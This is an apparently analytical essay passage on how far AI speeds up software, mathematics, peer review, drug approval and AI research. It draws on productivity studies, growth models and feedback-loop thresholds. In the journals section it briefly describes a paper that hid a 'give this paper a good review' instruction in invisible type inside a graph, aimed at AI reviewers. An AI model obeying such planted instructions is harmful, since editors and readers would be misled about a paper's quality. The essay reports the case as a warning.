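In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

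| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, and AI output counts only to the extent that people review it. They estimate σ between the previous stage's output and human effort at 0.25, which would mean a strong bottleneck. Tadepalli wrote that no estimate of σ between human and AI work exists. Their estimate comes close to filling that gap, although it covers software production, not research.

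If human effort is fixed, the limit at each stage is (1 − θ)^(−σ/(1 − σ)), where θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output. This is the same limit as for a laboratory that can't hire more people. If θ is 75% at each of the last two stages, the model roughly reproduces the fall from 2.5 to 1.3. Under those assumptions, an infinite number of pull requests would raise releases only 1.32-fold, so developers would already have almost the whole gain. This result assumes that developers don't move time from writing code to reviewing it. Demirer and colleagues fixed human effort to keep the model tractable, and acknowledge that developers would adjust in practice.

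Another possible reason releases rose so little is the way output is counted. A team that publishes a new version every month makes 12 releases a year, however much each contains, and 17 times as many lines of code may not be 17 times as much useful work.

Demand may also be weak. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps in the three months after release. The share of new apps that never reached even a modest audience rose. They suggest the additional apps may be poor or users may need time to discover them, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. People also have limited time for apps. If nobody wants another release, even instant review won't lead to one, and an estimate of σ that attributes the shortfall to human effort will be too low.

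Review was a real constraint at the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers had twice the load and took longer to get through it. If weak demand were the only limit, they would have had time to spare. Weak demand is a more plausible limit on public GitHub projects, many of which have no paying customers. The 0.25 is therefore better evidence that something after coding limits output than that the limit is human review.

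### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics is well suited to automated checking because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

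On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. On average, a result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

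OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. This second Infobae article, from the end of November, still counts three withdrawals and reports that about 42% of the main results are formalised in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

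Formal checking saves a great deal of reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, for ten results OpenAI released in August, a reader who wants to know whether the formal version matches the claims has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The reader should also make sure that nobody added an unusual axiom or left in the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, but a computer can check for both.

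Making sure that a formal statement has the intended meaning is harder. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. If someone defined the distance between two natural numbers as *a* − *b*, it would be zero whenever *b* was larger. Lean could then accept a valid proof of a theorem that uses this definition, even though the theorem would not be about distance.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of the earlier results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and OpenAI didn't seem to take those papers into account in its first announcement. Somebody also has to judge whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and that one had a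 formal verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A correct proof that nobody understands still settles the question, but it gives other mathematicians little to build on.

Formalisation can reduce the human work of checking proofs but not eliminate it, as a rough calculation shows. If an expert needs 40 hours to check an ordinary proof, but only five to compare a formal statement with the claim and judge its importance, then checking the 722 manuscripts without Lean would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. It would take about ten years if 42% of them had a complete formalisation, and about two if all of them did. Experts can divide the work, but OpenAI could run its model on thousands more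 problems while they read.

When a proof has no formal version that a computer can check, experts must judge even whether it is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Only five of the ten proofs appeared to be correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

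### Journals, ethics boards and drug regulators

Mathematicians don't need permission to use a theorem, but in other fields institutions both check work and authorise it. A journal's reviewers look for errors, and its editors decide whether to publish. AI is adding to the errors. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* covers an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers, which found that one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The auditors used AI to identify the fabricated citations, so journals could presumably do the same before publication.

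Authors can try to manipulate an AI reviewer. One published paper contained a hidden instruction to give the work a good review, written inside a graph in tiny type of the same colour. The publisher retracted the paper. A journal that relied on AI to check submissions would have to guard against this kind of trick, which wouldn't work on a person.

Checking also takes up researchers' time before they submit anything. In *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, the economist Fletcher describes how setting up a project now takes him almost no effort because of AI, but he doesn't finish any more projects than before. He also has to check the AI's results, which have errors in unexpected places. He proposes having a research assistant repeat the analysis from scratch without AI. That could catch errors that someone reading the code would miss, but he also considers telling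 the assistant roughly what answer to expect. An assistant who gets that answer has little reason to keep looking for mistakes, so the check would be less independent.

Ethics boards decide whether the risks to a study's participants are acceptable. The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, already exempts some kinds of low-risk study and lets a single experienced board member approve others without a full meeting. AI could help sort applications and find missing information, but under these rules it couldn't replace the board's decision on a risky trial.

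Regulatory review accounts for about 14% of a new drug's development time but less than 1% of its cost, according to estimates by Sertkaya and colleagues. If every earlier stage, including clinical trials, became instant and free, a drug would reach patients about seven times as fast and cost about 150 times less to develop. Some of the delay is a matter of policy. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application for review, or within six if the drug has priority.

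### A small fixed cost or a growing queue

The low cost of drug review is a good reason to think approval needn't hold research back for long. If regulators hired twice as many reviewers, the extra salaries would add less than 1% to the cost of a drug. One approval can also cover a lot of work. An ethics board that approves a procedure for collecting blood samples doesn't have to approve each sample, so the approval work per result falls as AI helps researchers get more results from the same samples. Companies can do something similar with code by deciding in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, as He and colleagues recommend.

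Research output can grow much faster than the number of people who approve it. Suppose an office can decide 100 applications a month, and the applications arrive at random and vary in difficulty. In the simplest queueing model, the average time to a decision, in months, is 1 divided by the difference between 100 and the number of applications that arrive each month. If more than 100 arrive each month, the backlog grows without limit.

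| Applications a month | Time to a decision |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | less than a day |
| 90 | 3 days |
| 99 | 1 month |
| 110 | about 5 weeks after one year, and rising |
| 200 | 12 months after one year, and rising |

An office that can decide 100 applications a month and copes easily with 90 can therefore get into trouble after a small increase. It can also end up approving fewer good applications. Suppose 60 of the original 90 deserve approval, and AI then makes applications so easy to write that 110 weak ones arrive each month as well. If the office deals with them in order of arrival and each takes equally long, only 30 of the 100 it decides each month will deserve approval, half as many as before. A quick AI check that removed the weakest applications would solve much of this problem, provided it didn't also remove the unusual good ones.

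The software company had a backlog of reviews and then changed its rules, all within about ten months. Public institutions may not change theirs as quickly. A company that skips a review suffers much of the harm from a mistake itself and can reverse a bad change the same day. Ethics boards and drug regulators exist to protect other people from harm that may be irreversible, so they have much better reason to keep a person in charge of the decision even when the backlog is long.

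## Whether the human tasks shrink fast enough

A limit calculated from the tasks people do today applies only while people keep doing them. In Benjamin Jones's example, infinitely good machines could speed up research 2.25-fold if people kept all the tasks they do now, and 225-fold if they kept a tenth of them. The limit rises whenever machines take over another task, so how fast they do so may matter more than the current limit.

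The next table shows how the limit would change at three rates, with σ = 0.5. The first two rates are the starting values in simulations by Jones and Tonetti, who based one on US business as a whole and the other on the computer industry. The third rate is invented.

| Years from now | Machines take over 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year | 4% a year | 20% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
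| 5 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 21 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 195 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 17,000 |

If the human tasks shrink by 1.7% a year, a laboratory planning a five-year project can treat the limit on the speed of discovery as nearly fixed. If they shrink by 20% a year, the limit soon rises so high that the quality of the machines matters more.

### Automation that feeds on itself

Aghion and colleagues treat the rate of automation as given, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model it depends on progress. New ideas make machines much better at every task and people slightly better. Firms hand a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply, and they spend a fixed share of output on finding more ideas.

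Handing a task from people to machines brings no gain at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes as the machines improve faster than people do. A robot that improves 3.6% a year faster than a technician will be about twice as cost-effective as the technician 20 years after the switch. If the gap is 9.5% a year, it will be six times as cost-effective.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They set σ at 0.3 and φ at −2, and assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. The historical data can't show what will happen to the last few tasks, so they simulate three possibilities: people always do 3% of tasks, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything.

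| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy resembles computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6% a year | 9.5% a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Outcome if 3% of tasks stay human | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |
| Outcome if human tasks dwindle towards zero | Growth slowly approaches 19% | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |
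| Outcome if machines do everything | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. The three paths in that column are almost identical for 75 years, so whether a few tasks stay human forever hardly affects growth this century. In the computing column, the effect is very large within 40 years.

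Growth can explode in the dwindling case even though people still do some tasks on every date. Whether it does depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. In the notation used here, it is approximately

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_{\ell} + \dfrac{q}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

where *g*ₗ is the rate at which people improve, *q* is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks, and *g*_Y is the initial growth of total output, which is 3% a year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the rate of population growth. The full calculation gives a Φ of 2.06 for computing and 0.95 for past patterns. With 1% population growth, a Φ of 0.95 means long-run growth of 19%.

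Because Φ is so close to 1, the long-run forecast is very sensitive to the assumptions. With everything else unchanged, the approximate formula gives a Φ of about 0.88 at σ = 0.2, which implies long-run growth of about 7% a year. At σ = 0.5, Φ would be about 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. The forecast of a slow start is less sensitive, since growth takes a very long time to move away from 2% when Φ is near 1.

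The published numbers have also changed. Jones and Tonetti put income at 19% above trend by 2060 in their January 2026 version, but at 13% in the March version. In January they warned that their ChatGPT estimates of past automation were the "weak link" in their results. They revised the paper again in May. In Charles Jones's slides from that month, growth in the fast case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", rises to 13%.

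The model makes ideas out of the economy's general output, so research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else the economy produces and has no β or σ of its own. The model therefore can't represent a world in which machines take over most of mathematics by 2030 while hospitals and building sites hardly change, or one in which factories are fully automated but drug trials still take years. Its 2.5% forecast is for the whole economy, and the speed of discovery in any one field could be very different.

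Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) leaves the pace open, with scenarios for modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI, published the paper.

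### Objections to the slow path

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. He was responding to the January version, but most of his points also apply to the later ones.

One concerns where innovation goes. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, but in practice companies that sell tools to laboratories have a strong incentive to work on the bottleneck. In the laboratory described earlier, machines do nine of the ten tasks at a ten-thousandth of what people would cost, and the one human task takes 92% of the budget. Making that task 17% cheaper would save as much money as making the other nine free.

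But wages have risen for two centuries, and inventors have always had good reason to replace expensive labour, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year presumably already includes their efforts. The objection works only if AI makes it easier, not just more profitable, to direct research at difficult tasks.

Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves tractors. He suggests adding digital workers, which companies could accumulate by investing in AI. Digital workers would remove the main drag on growth if they could do the tasks that machines can't do now, but if they could do only what machines already do, they would be another kind of machine. So most of the disagreement is about which tasks AI will be able to do.

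His last suggestion, that AI might make people more productive at the tasks they keep, is easier to test. When 3% of tasks stay human, growth in the model settles at 0.5% a year because that is how fast people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose that figure by introspection. If AI tools made people 2% better at those tasks every year, growth would settle at 2%, as fast as today's, even with a permanent human bottleneck.

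The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger thinks robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that might need people for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring an old building. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow, and notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

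The point about the data is right, and it applies to any forecast based on historical automation. The date for robots has less support, because it relies mainly on the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, and on the assumption that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones gives driverless cars as a counterexample, since they raced across a desert in a 2005 competition, more than 20 years ago. Bayesian Investor also goes too far in saying that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blog predicts that energy will be a limit after 2030, and σ would determine how much an energy shortage holds back everything else.

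The economist Pascual Restrepo gives the theoretical case for eventual automation in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing power can in principle do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to continued growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. In his model, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands, though people may keep doing some supplementary work. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

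If the assumption holds, this conclusion follows, and a task that is merely expensive to automate can't limit growth forever. But the argument doesn't show when such a task would stop limiting growth. It also concerns only what machines are able to do, so it doesn't settle what happens to approvals that only people can legally give.

### New tasks and steps that disappear

Most of these forecasts, fast and slow, start from a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat most apparent novelties as new ways of doing something old. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. When σ is below 1, adding a genuinely new task to the list could even reduce output, because the economy would have one more potential weak link.

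Research tools seem to create new work for people, as physicists found with their detectors. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the US policy research group EIG, argues that the remaining tasks in a job may also expand.

A few new tasks each year are enough to keep human tasks from disappearing. Suppose a field has 20 human tasks, machines take over a fifth of them every year, and new tools create two more. After ten years, 11 human tasks would remain, compared with about two if no new ones were added. The number would never fall below ten, because at that point machines would take over two tasks a year and new tools would add two. Getting down to two human tasks would require either much faster automation or AI that could do most of the new tasks from the start.

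Redesign has the opposite effect, because a laboratory can sometimes eliminate a step without automating it. The laboratory with nine automated tasks and one human task is again an example, this time with machines 100 times as cost-effective as people and σ at 0.5.

| What the laboratory does | Further speedup |
| --- | --- |
| Makes machines infinitely good at their present nine tasks | 3.6 |
| Automates the human task, at the machines' usual cost | 3.6 |
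| Redesigns the project so that nobody has to do the human task | 4.5 |

Removing a step is better than automating it because the laboratory then pays for neither a person nor a machine to do it. In the earlier cancer example, good enough predictions removed three of the four six-week waits.

The calculation assumes that the result is just as good without the step, which is often hard to achieve. If a review catches one serious error in 30 cases, skipping it makes the project faster but less reliable. Redesign can also be slow. The *'tech economics' directory* on the essayist Gwern's website argues that companies have built their processes around people so thoroughly that they must rethink those processes to benefit from automation. Otherwise they end up with software that imitates an office worker. According to Jones's slides, electricity and computers took 50 years to change the economy.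 A new laboratory can start with a better design, but a hospital running a trial has to work with its existing staff, records and rules.

### AI companies as a test

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs because they have the best tools, do much of their work on computers, and can change their own procedures. Their reported use of AI has risen very fast.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
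| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running AI models for internal coding | Level in early 2026 | About 100 times as large by July 2026 |

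All these figures come from the companies. Anthropic published the first in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and the third in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite the other two. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. People still supervised that work, so the 26% is not the automated share β, which counts only tasks done without any human involvement.

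The pace of AI progress has not doubled over the same period, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

This looks like a Baumol bottleneck, and the numbers fit one. Suppose coding was 20% of the cost of AI research and became eight times as productive. Research would then speed up by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.5 for any σ from 0 to 1. Even that assumption is generous, since eight times as many lines of code need not be eight times as much useful work. The 26% figure gives a similar result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. On that basis, if AI did 26% of the researchers'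 work at no cost, research would speed up by a factor of 1.1 with σ close to 0, 1.2 at σ = 0.5 and 1.6 at σ = 0.8.

So we wouldn't expect a doubling yet even if the bottleneck were weak. The lack of one is evidence against the idea that automating most of the coding is nearly the same as automating AI research, but we can't use it to determine whether σ is 0.3 or 0.8.

The index is also an insensitive measure for this purpose. According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, which adds about seven points to the index. Most of the rest comes from larger training runs. If algorithms started improving twice as fast, the index would rise by about 23 points a year, up from about 16. Noise in the index could easily hide a small acceleration.

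Several other explanations fit the steady trend, and they have different implications for what should happen next.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments and human judgment are weak links | Better coding adds little, and progress jumps when AI takes over another step or a company gets more computing for experiments |
| Companies overstate the gains | Controlled comparisons find small improvements even in coding |
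| New ideas are getting harder to find | Research effort keeps rising faster than progress, even where no single step is holding it up |
| The gains take time to appear | Models released in 2027 improve noticeably faster |
| Other inputs are growing more slowly | Algorithms improve faster while training runs grow less than before |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The last could be checked if companies published how much computing they use to train each model, but estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. The weak-link explanation also predicts that companies will spend a rising share of their money on whatever AI can't speed up, but they don't publish enough detail to check this.

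### How strong the feedback loop has to be

AI companies differ from most laboratories in one important way, because their product is also a research tool. Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it multiplies three numbers:

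$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gained per index point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing and the Epoch index, in which a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 of a point. For the loop to sustain itself, that 0.6 of a point has to make research about 10% more productive, which is roughly 15% for each full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

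The current value is probably lower. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers, which also relied on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

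| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point |
| --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| 9.4 times | 15% |

Even these figures may be too high for this purpose, because they cover only people's work, not the whole research effort. If people account for a third of the effort and σ is 1, quadrupling their productivity multiplies total effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

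A loop below the threshold still helps. At 9% a point, an initial 10% gain in efficiency would lead to another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. But the gains would then fade, so keeping up the same rate of progress would require more chips or more people.

The gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring, because the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became far more useful to researchers. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

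The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they cite other estimates that range from 2.5-fold a year for the first phase of training large models to tenfold for all stages of development together. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold would be 18% with 2.5-fold growth in efficiency and 7% with tenfold growth. Nine percent would pass only the lower threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, given how much more computing OpenAI uses for coding agents. That would raise the threshold, because the same progress would have taken more effort.

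Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration lasts. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and computing for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as inputs that could weaken the loop. In one of their examples, a training process needs two algorithms, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However good that algorithm becomes, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other algorithm, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Some parts of a process also have a natural ceiling. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that.

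Improvements in algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a company has enough computing power for training to use them. In that case, AI researchers could invent algorithms much faster without making AI much better until somebody built the data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

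Revenue could have the opposite effect, because more capable AI brings in money that pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. This second loop can relieve one company's shortage of computing even if AI has hardly affected the wider economy. It runs more slowly than the first, because a company can adopt a better algorithm as soon as it finds one but has to wait for a data centre and its power supply.
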